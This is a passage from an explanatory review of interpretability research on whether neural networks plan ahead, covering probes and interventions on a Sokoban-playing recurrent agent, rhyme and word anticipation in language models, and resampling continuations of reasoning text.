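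The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates each square's numbers using that square, its immediate neighbours and a rough summary of the whole board. Before each move, it makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers.

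DRC agents are model-free, meaning they have no built-in world model. This one learned from reward alone over 250 million steps, and it solves 97.3% of new levels of the kind it trained on. Guez and colleagues had noticed that DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for the first few steps. That could be a sign of planning, but it is only behavioural evidence, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network.

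### A plan in the form of a map

They guessed that an agent with this kind of memory would store its plan square by square, and trained probes to predict two things about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto it again, and from which direction it will next do so;
- whether the agent will push a box off it again, and in which direction the next box will go.

Both questions have five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers come from what the agent did in the rest of the episode. A probe's predictions for all 64 squares form a map of arrows, which mostly join up into routes from boxes to targets.

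"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could be very accurate without predicting any routes. Bush and colleagues therefore averaged the F1 scores for the five answers, weighting each equally. The averages below are calculated from the scores they report for each answer.

| What the probe reads | Agent's next entry | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
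| A 3×3 patch of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations at one square, depending on the layer | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Activations in a 3×3 patch, depending on the layer | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

The gap is large, but the one-square baseline is very weak. Its input is only what the square holds, such as a wall or a box, while the activations at that square contain information from all over the board. With patches of up to 7×7 squares, the baselines improved much more than the activation probes did. The comparison shows that the network has computed something about each square's future that a simple probe can't get from the nearby squares, but not how the network computed it.

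The agent doesn't seem to store its plan as a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on all the activations in a layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes but did only slightly better than their baseline. In a map of arrows, the way the arrows join shows the order of the moves along a route. The map may not specify which route comes first, so it is a somewhat looser plan than a sequence of actions.

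### More time on the same board

To see how the maps develop, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded maps increasingly matched what the agent later did.

The board here is the same at every tick, unlike in a branch pair, so any change in the map must come from the network's own computation. This comparison works only because the DRC has a memory.

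However, the score measures how well a map predicts the agent's behaviour, not how good the plan is. An agent that settled firmly on a bad route would also score well. Levels with a corridor give better evidence that the extra time improves the plan. In these levels, one box is beside a target at the mouth of the corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The obvious first move, pushing the near box onto its target, earns a point but blocks the corridor.

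Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, of length 2, without any extra steps, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with corridors of length 14. In the examples they show, the decoded route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor during the extra steps. Once the route reaches the mouth of the corridor, the agent's planned first push changes.

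A simpler process could also explain the timing. A signal meaning "there is still a box down here" would take longer to travel along a longer corridor, even if the network didn't work out a route. The growing line of arrows is more specific evidence for a route, but it comes from a handful of chosen examples.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar effects in a DRC agent they trained themselves. Six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7% and helped more on levels with longer solutions. Without the extra steps, the agent tended to push the first box too early in levels where this could make the puzzle unsolvable.

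The agent often gains time on its own by walking in circles before it starts pushing boxes. Its decoded plans change 60% faster during these loops than at other times. When the researchers retrained the agent with a low-penalty "do nothing" action, it replaced some of this circling with standing still, as one would expect if the loops serve to gain time.

During the first 50 million steps of training, the probes' scores on the maps rose together with the number of additional levels that the agent solved when given extra time. This is weak evidence that one depends on the other, since many things improve as an agent trains.

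### Making the agent take the long way round

The strongest evidence from Bush and colleagues comes from intervention pairs in their two-route levels. In the set described earlier, the agent can walk a short or a long way to the boxes. They also built a set in which three boxes are already next to targets and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. It normally chooses the short one.

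In both sets, the researchers placed "never" vectors on the short route, repeating them at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five trained probes and five random ones.

| Layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
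|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well at changing the agent's route. In the third layer, their results varied so much that at least one of the five must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels. Almost any disturbance along the short path may sometimes keep the agent off it. Also, the 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they provide fewer than 200 independent tests.

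The box's route in the third layer is the most convincing case, although its success rate is lower than for the agent's route. Random vectors rarely worked in this case. The effect is also less direct, because the added vectors specify only where the box should go and the network has to compute the agent's steps. For example, to push a box right instead of down, the agent must first walk to the box's left side. Vectors for the agent's own route could instead act as simple instructions to avoid some squares and enter another.

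After four steps with the intervention, the decoded map showed the long route, including arrows on squares that the researchers had not edited. This suggests that the network extended the edit into a complete plan. But by then the agent's position could have differed between the two runs, so the change in the map may reflect different movement rather than a new plan. It would be cleaner to make the agent stand still, apply the vectors, and compare the maps before it moves.

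Editing the plan can also help the agent. The researchers built 200 more corridor levels, again from 25 designs, and the agent solved none of them without extra time. Adding one arrow that led into the corridor, or one that moved the nearer box out of the way, often let it solve them immediately. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, the arrow into the corridor worked very well, but the arrow for the box did no better than a random vector. Making a network solve a puzzle it would otherwise fail is much harder than disrupting it, so this is good evidence that the network uses the arrows as a plan.

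Interventions were less reliable on ordinary hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations at the current square of the agent or a box to indicate a different direction. The agent followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases for boxes but only 7.1% for its own movement. When they counted a case as successful if any of the three other directions worked without causing an obvious dead end, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.

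This may be partly because hard levels seldom offer a second good route. The agent tended to resist changes that would trap a box, and when the researchers stopped intervening, it usually went back to a better plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest this happened because they had edited only one square, so the rest of the map still contained the old plan and may have contradicted the edit. The agent could also have been evaluating the plan they had imposed.

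### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes the same DRC network in more detail. The network's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and many of them have a simple meaning. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent is going to push a box right from that square. The researchers call these path channels and found 59 of them: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions.

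Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover later steps. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, for example when one box has to cross it now and another later in a different direction.

To test whether these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased the channels' values from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases. Editing the agent's own channels worked in 53.2%, probably because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

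The network extends routes using its kernels, which are small grids of weights that a convolutional layer applies in the same way at every square. Some kernels pass activity in a "box right" channel one square to the right, which extends a route forwards from a box. Others pass it one square to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channels to another's, which lets a route turn.

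In an idealised example, a box is in row 1, column 1, its target is in row 3, column 3, and the floor around them is open. The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets start both routes at both ends. On the box's square, "box down" and "box right" both become active. "Box right" also becomes active just left of the target, in row 3, column 2, and "box down" just above it, in row 2, column 3.
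2. Other kernels extend each piece by one square. From the box, "box down" spreads to row 2, column 1, and "box right" to row 1, column 2. From the target, "box right" spreads back to row 3, column 1, and "box down" to row 1, column 3. Both routes are now complete.
3. On the box's square, the two directions suppress each other, so a small advantage for one soon grows until it shuts the other off. In this network, "box down" reinforces itself more strongly than "box right", so the agent pushes the box down first.

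This sequence occurred in a real level with two equally good routes. Both routes were visible in the channels during the first step, and the network settled on one during the next. When the researchers removed the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels, both routes stayed active.

Now suppose there is a wall in row 3, column 1. The network gives walls negative values in the path channels, and the kernels that extend routes also spread these values from the wall back up the column to the box's square. "Box down" weakens there, and "box right" becomes the stronger of the two. The network thus drops the blocked route without a separate mechanism for backtracking.

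In one large level, a route growing back from the target reached a dead end. Negative values then spread back to an earlier junction, and the route continued along another branch until it met the one growing from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the dead end positive, the planned route went through the wall. They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at places where part of a route had faded next to a negative value. The change prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

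This account also led to a way to improve the network. Because the network had trained on small boards, its routes faded when they became too long, and it failed a 40×40 version of the dead-end level. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the routes by 1.2 let it solve that level. Such a simple change would be unlikely to help if the researchers had misunderstood what those weights do. The May 2026 version of the paper also reports path channels and extension kernels in four more DRC networks trained from different random starting points.

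### Is this search?

Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that their agent doesn't do this. They found no evidence that it held several plans at once and no representation of each plan's value. The agent's benefit from extra time also didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in the same level.

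*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* answers part of this objection by showing that two routes can be active at once and that a mechanism chooses between them. It also compares the strength of a path channel to an action value, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. But the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The network usually picks the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner.

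The missing value for length is only a weak argument against search. Breadth-first search, a standard way to find the shortest path through a maze, doesn't compare the lengths of complete paths either. It explores outwards one step at a time and stops when it reaches the goal, so the first path it finds is the shortest. The DRC network does something similar from both ends at once, but its results are less reliable.

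A more serious question is how much the network evaluates besides whether a route is open. In some examples from Bush and colleagues, the network first plans to push two boxes onto the same target and then redirects one of them, sometimes because the other box can't reach any other target. In another, it abandons a short route that would have blocked the agent's way to a different box. These changes require more than detecting walls, and the account of path channels doesn't explain them in the same detail. It also doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

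Bush and colleagues also changed the walls partway through an episode. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network used the shortcut in only three of five examples. A planner that reconsidered all its options at every step would have found the other two shortcuts. Competition between routes may explain the failures, because a route that is already selected suppresses the alternatives.

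The agent seems to plan. It represents possible routes, drops those that run into obstacles, and uses the rest to choose its moves. Whether this is search depends mostly on how much evaluation a process must do to count as search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further and presents the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues its own goals through internal reasoning. That description is reasonable if connecting boxes to targets counts as a goal, but such a goal is much narrower than the term usually suggests.

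### Other agents and other games

The DRC suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory has the same layout as the board, its kernels move information between neighbouring squares, and boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route, so a different network or game might not produce the same kind of planning.

Bush and colleagues tested two other DRC agents, one with a single layer and nine ticks per move, and one with nine layers and a single tick. The second is closer to an ordinary recurrent network. Using probes, they found similar maps in both agents. They could also redirect both by intervening, although the vectors had to be four times stronger for the nine-layer agent, which represented the maps clearly only in some of its later layers.

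They also tested a ResNet, which had no memory between steps and so had to rebuild any plan at each one. Its maps of the boxes' routes became more accurate over roughly the first ten of its 24 layers, and its maps of the agent's route over roughly the first 16. This fits a plan that develops from layer to layer. But interventions on both kinds of route worked very well in the first layer, where the probes were less accurate than in later layers. The researchers suggest that an early plan is easier to change, but they didn't test this.

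The evidence from other games is much weaker. In Mini PacMan, where the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it, probes for the agent's next entry to each square detected little. After some experimentation, Bush and colleagues got better results with probes that covered only the next 16 steps, but the scores were still fairly low, and they report no interventions. They suspect that the agent plans towards changing goals, such as a nearby pill, so a fixed number of steps captures its plans only roughly.

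*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes model-free agents that search for food in an open-ended environment. A decoder could use an agent's memory to recover its position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The study presents this as support for long-range planning, but the agents often returned to the centre of the environment, so a decoder could predict some of their future positions from that habit alone. Without an intervention on the decoded positions, it is hard to tell whether the agents use them to choose where to go.

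AI systems have also repeated some of the Sokoban analysis. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. The research agents had no internet access or description of the original results. On average, they recovered 75.8% of the 11 findings that Du and Chung listed from the original paper, mostly those about probes. They did worse on interventions and did not find that routes grow from both ends.

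This is some evidence that the probe results don't depend on one team's choices, but it isn't fully independent. Chung worked on both studies, and the language models behind the research agents came out after the original paper, so it may have been in their training data. The research agents also studied Sokoban, so their results don't show that the findings apply to other games.

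## Do language models settle on a later word before writing towards it?

A Sokoban agent can store its route on a map of the board, but a language model has no board and writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming couplets are a simple way to test whether it plans ahead, because the second line has to end with a particular sound. If the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the second might be "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The model may have settled on "night", or at least on its sound, before writing "and". Or it may have written the line word by word and chosen a rhyme only at the end.

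Researchers can test whether a model plans a rhyme in advance by using two versions of a poem's first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". They run the model on both and copy its activations at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If those activations hold the planned rhyme, the model's second line should now rhyme with "fear", even though the first line still ends in "fright".

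### Traces of later words

The first studies tested only whether a model's activations contain information about later words. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used the activations of the open language model GPT-J-6B at a single token to predict what the model would write after the next token. At some layers, these predictions matched the model's own more than 48% of the time.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for such results. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the next token. In "breadcrumbs", what the model computes for the next token also happens to be useful later.

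Ordinary training encourages pre-caching. If ℓᵢ is the error in predicting what follows token i, training adjusts the computation at token i to reduce

ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + ℓᵢ₊₂ + …

Wu and colleagues removed this incentive by training "myopic" models, in which training adjusts the computation at token i only to reduce ℓᵢ. Computation at later tokens can still use the earlier activations, but training no longer adjusts those activations to improve later predictions.

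On an artificial task where storing intermediate results helps greatly, ordinary models had almost no error, while myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, the difference was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version given only the current token. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text without any pre-caching. The gap grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, Wu and colleagues started those runs from models already trained the ordinary way, so part of the gap may come from having to unlearn that training.

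*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, pre-cached features contribute less than other features to predicting tokens up to five places ahead. It concludes that the ability to predict these later tokens doesn't come from implicit planning.

A breadcrumb can be part of a plan, so that conclusion goes too far. If a model writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant", its representation of "accountant" helps with the next token as well as a later one, so myopic training would not discourage it. The distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs concerns why training produced a representation, not whether the model uses it to write towards a later word.

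How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mostly had information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also had a fair amount about later ones.

### Rabbit or habit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, changed the words a model wrote later rather than only predicting them. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. They could also insert a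 feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, and get a line ending in "green".

"Like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit", and "a powerful" leads to "habit". This change in the middle of the line is more interesting than the change of rhyme, because a model that looked for a rhyme only at the last word would have written the same words before it.

This is look-ahead rather than planning by the standard of the chess studies, because one later word is not a sequence of actions, and finding two candidates active at once doesn't show that Haiku compared the lines they would lead to. Researchers who study language models usually call it planning anyway.

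Lindsey and colleagues' evidence was a few examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also points out that they did not analyse the activations at the last word of the first line. That word turned out to matter a great deal in open models.

### Exchanging the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran the swap described above on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know where a model stores information about the coming rhyme and whether it uses what is stored there.

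The researchers first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word that the model went on to write, then tested them on 200 other couplets. On general text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes did far better on couplets, where the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average.

The rhyme was also easier to decode at the line break than at the first token of the second line, at least in the larger models. At the best layer, the difference in accuracy rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest. In the other two families, the difference was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest ones. The probe results alone suggest that models increasingly plan their rhymes at the line break as they get larger.

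The patching results were very different. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts, sampled 20 completions per pair for each intervention, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt. The table shows some of the results from exchanging the activations in all layers at one position.

| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
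| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui exchanged one layer at a time, the effect there peaked at 63% in layer 33 of 62, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Five pairs are also very few for estimating an interval. Still, no plausible error would close the gap between this model and the others.

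Patching at different layers also shows when the information moves, because a patch at one layer changes only what later layers read from that position. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Information about the rhyme had apparently moved from the last word to the line break. Patching the comma between them had almost no effect.

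Attention heads carry out this move. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word, and the top five were all in layers 28 and 30. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but replacing the outputs of all five at the line break switched the rhyme in 46% of completions.

Ma and Rui used a stricter test to isolate the route from the last word through these heads. They swapped only the last word's activations, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The rhyme switched in 57% of completions, which is 90% of the 63% peak. Random sets of heads had no effect. The 90% is a rough figure because there were so few prompts, but the five heads clearly carry most of the information.

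### Rhyming by looking back

The other models can rhyme without using the line break because a transformer doesn't have to carry the rhyme forward. Each new token can attend to every earlier one, so "fright" is as available at the end of the second line as at its beginning. A model can write "and hoped that dawn would end the" without regard to sound, then attend to "fright" and choose "night". A swap at the last word of the first line works because it changes the information later tokens get from that word, whereas a swap at the line break does nothing if no later token gets the rhyme from there.

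This also explains how a probe can succeed at a position the model doesn't rely on. The line break attends to the last word too, and may encode its sound without any later token getting that information from the line break.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found a mechanism of this kind in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into sparse features, and traced how the features affect one another. The larger models begin the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line. The model retrieves features for the rhyming sound from there, and these features then promote a rhyming word.

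Interventions supported this account. Near the start of the second line, strengthening the features for an approaching line ending made all but the smallest model produce a rhyme more than two tokens early. Suppressing these features cut those models' rhyming rate below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed every time.

Maar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters. They steered 23 models by adding a vector to the activations at the last word of the first line, and this changed the rhyme in every model. To get the vector, they averaged the activations over first lines with one rhyme, such as "-ain", subtracted the average for another, such as "-ick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5.

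But steering an early layer at the last word is much like replacing the word in the prompt. Any model that rhymes by looking back at that word would respond, even if it had prepared nothing. The line break is a better place to test for preparation because it has no sound to rhyme with. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, an older model that Ma and Rui did not test, so the two studies' findings agree.

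Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend entirely on the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break alone, or to the last word alone, the model still rhymed well. It stopped rhyming well only when they blocked both. The model can evidently use either position, although Ma and Rui describe a "handoff" from one to the other.

### Does the rest of the line lead up to the rhyme?

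Changing the rhyme shows only what Hanna and Ameisen call forward planning, where an early representation causes a later word. They also require backward planning, where the same representation shapes the words in between so that they lead to it. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and later write it. But its next word will be "is" whatever the capital is called, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't affect that choice.

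Ma and Rui's experiment doesn't test for backward planning. They counted only the final rhymes, and the prompts they list already include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that".

Maar and colleagues tested this by taking second lines that a model had written, removing the last word and the whole first line, and asking the model to fill in the ending. If the line had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should often find a word with the right sound even without the first line to rhyme with. All 23 models did so more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the original line towards another rhyme, the models recovered that rhyme about as often as unsteered ones.

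Subject matter could account for part of this. A first line about fright makes a second line about darkness more likely, and "hoped that dawn would end the" suggests "night" even without a rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because the text of the first line stays the same. Averaging over 85 lines also removes most of the subject matter from the vector, though words like "night", "light" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound.

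Hanna and Ameisen got a mostly negative result with a different test. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes about 60% of the time. The words in between also changed more than random sampling would explain.

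However, the new words did not make the models more likely to produce the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the models complete each one while still steering them towards the new rhyme. The models produced that rhyme equally often in both cases.

Since both studies include Qwen3 models, the different conclusions probably come from the tests. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering still gives the model the sound to produce, and the model can often find a suitable word whatever comes before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the only clues left were in the second line, and even a faint one could raise the score. For example, "in the" is a clue that the line will end in "night", but writing it requires planning only two or three words ahead.

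Other results suggest that most of the preparation happens late in the line. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line, but these usually affect the next word only near the end of that line. Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen-3 that, in some couplets, promote a specific word slightly before it appears. Steering with these features in simple stories sometimes produced phrases such as "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the promoted word, made sense and had adapted to it.

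### A sound or a word

Rhyme information at the line break may just be the sound of the first line's last word, copied forward one or two tokens. To settle on a later word, a model has to choose one of the many words that rhyme with the first line's ending.

Maar and colleagues tested this by steering towards either "night" or "light" after a first line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a representation of the sound alone would not favour one over the other. Steering at the line break changed the frequency of the target word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. They describe this effect as weaker than those on the rhyming sound, and report the experiment for only one prompt. The results suggest that Gemma-3-27B may represent particular words to some extent, as Haiku did with "rabbit", while Gemma-2-9B mostly represents the sound.

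Evidence that models anticipate specific words is better over shorter distances. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a researcher on the Haiku study gives the example of Claude answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To write "An", Claude has to anticipate a word that starts with a vowel.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this systematically with 458 descriptions, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and removing such features made "an" less likely. Where models had wrongly written "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. Random features had no such effect.

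The features might have promoted "an" directly, because "an" and "accountant" often occur together. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention with the model's other features frozen. The effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

A second task shows that a model can work out a later word without using it to choose the word before it. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the verb should be "is", because the number will be 1. The smaller models gave the right number after either "is" or "are", but they chose the wrong verb and wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

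Maar and colleagues got similar results by steering at the end of a question. Steering from "elephant" towards "whale", for example, made "a" more common and "an" less common, and pairs like this worked in all 23 models. But the steering vector comes from whole questions, so it may push towards the article as well as the noun. In one question about how many keys were left, steering made Gemma-3-27B write "is" in 93% of answers and "1" in 58%, although the right answer was 3. Adding "is" to the prompt never produced "1", so the steering must have changed the number directly. It is less clear whether the number then changed the verb, since the vector could have affected both.

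### Searching for planned words in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) applied a strict test for planning to a small model, Gemma-2-2B. To pass, the model must have an early feature that promotes a specific later token. Suppressing that feature must change the next token and at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output.

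Nainani and colleagues gave the model the carrot line from the Haiku study, and it responded with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met their standard. The features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when the model combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion. They call this improvisation. However, their standard would miss a plan for a sound if the features for that sound did not also promote "habit" specifically.

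They also applied the method to 60 short Python exercises that the model had solved. The method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified. In one exercise, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. A feature for the "1" in the sorting rule was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the rule.

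Another example is less convincing. The exercise is to compute the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" in this formula to the word "find" in the instructions. But a language model's activations at a word depend only on the text up to that word, and "find" comes before the words that specify what to find. The activations at "find" therefore can't contain a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing the feature probably disrupted the model more generally, and the two criteria do not rule this out.

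### Predicting whole responses

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the weakest standard, counting a successful probe as evidence of planning. Their probes were small neural networks trained on a model's activations at the end of a prompt to predict six properties of the coming response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps and the animal that would appear in a story. The probes did clearly better than chance, and within each model family they did better on larger models. Dong and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the model uses this information to write the response.

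Hanna and Ameisen checked this for the story animals. Their probes worked about as well on Llama-3-8B as the original ones had. They then took pairs of prompts that had led to different animals and copied all the activations at the last token of the first prompt into the second. In every model tested, the first prompt's animal appeared in less than 10% of the stories, and in most cases the second prompt's animal stayed the same.

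The information the probes found was therefore not enough to determine the animal. The beginning of the story was still in the prompt, and a model can look back at it just as it looks back at a rhyme word. A probe may use the same clues, so if the story starts at a pond, it can predict a frog even if the model hasn't chosen one. The swap doesn't rule out a plan spread over several tokens, but the sentences leading up to the animals were generic, with phrases like "a small, curious" that would suit almost any of them.

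### Do the models disagree, or the tests?

The four studies that tested couplets in open models reached four different conclusions.

| Study | What it looks for | Models | Conclusion for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | An early feature for the exact word that also shapes the words before it | Gemma-2-2B | No planning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | An early feature for the rhyme, and a line that makes the rhyme easier to reach | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Forward planning, little backward planning |
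| Maar and colleagues | A rhyme that steering can change, and a line that hints at it | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Planning in every model |
| Ma and Rui | A rhyme that changes with the activations at the line break | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Only Gemma-3-27B |

Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. A model that looks back at "fright" when it needs a rhyme would pass a test that accepts steering at the last word of the line, but fail one that accepts steering only at the line break.

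However, the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is real. Ma and Rui used the same prompts and method on all 14 models, then found the same pattern when they steered the largest model of each family. Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the line break works in Gemma-3-27B and fails in most other models.

It is impossible to say what explains the contrast between Haiku and Gemma-2-2B. Both models completed essentially the same couplet, but researchers studied them with different tools and standards, and one couplet is little evidence.

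Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Llama-3.1-70B does not, although it is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, which does. The much smaller Gemma-2-9B also does. Hanna and Ameisen's title, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, fits their results for "a" and "an", where the larger Qwen-3 models clearly do better. For rhymes, model family seems to matter at least as much as size, perhaps because of differences in training or architecture that nobody has yet identified.

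## What do repeated continuations from one point in a text show?

A model planning a rhyme has to look only a few words ahead, but a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, may produce thousands of tokens between choosing a method and giving an answer. Researchers test which choices matter by cutting the text off at some point and letting the model finish it many times.

A researcher can make branch pairs from text by keeping everything up to the cut, the prefix, and adding a different token or sentence to each of two copies. The model then continues each copy many times, choosing its words with the usual randomness, and the researcher compares how often each final answer comes up. The method doesn't require access to the model's activations.

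Suppose a model has written five sentences about a word problem. In one copy the sixth sentence is "Let me set up an equation", and 70 of 100 continuations reach the right answer. In the other it is "Let me try a few numbers", and 40 of 100 do. The difference is 30 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = √0.0045 ≈ 0.067.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 17 to 43 points. The same success rates would mean much less with fewer continuations:

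| Continuations of each copy | Correct answers | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 and 4 | −12 to 72 |
| 30 | 21 and 12 | 6 to 54 |
| 100 | 70 and 40 | 17 to 43 |
| 400 | 280 and 160 | 23 to 37 |

The interval accounts only for random variation among continuations sampled from this one prefix. It is also valid only if the researcher picked the sentence in advance. Someone who tests all 144 sentences of a solution at the 5% level should expect about seven to look important by chance.

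### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced the term "forking token" for a token that leads to a very different outcome if the model writes a likely alternative instead. They studied GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position in an answer, they tried each token to which the model gave at least 5% probability, and sampled 30 continuations from it. They then averaged the results, weighting each token by its probability:

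oₜ = Σ_w p(w) · oₜ,w.

Here oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after token w, and oₜ is the distribution before the model picks a token. If the model in the example writes the equation sentence 60% of the time and the other sentence 40%, its chance of success before it writes either one is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 58%.

In one question, the model had to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June of a different year, and nearly all continuations from there gave her as the answer. Other forks were harder to explain. In a maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

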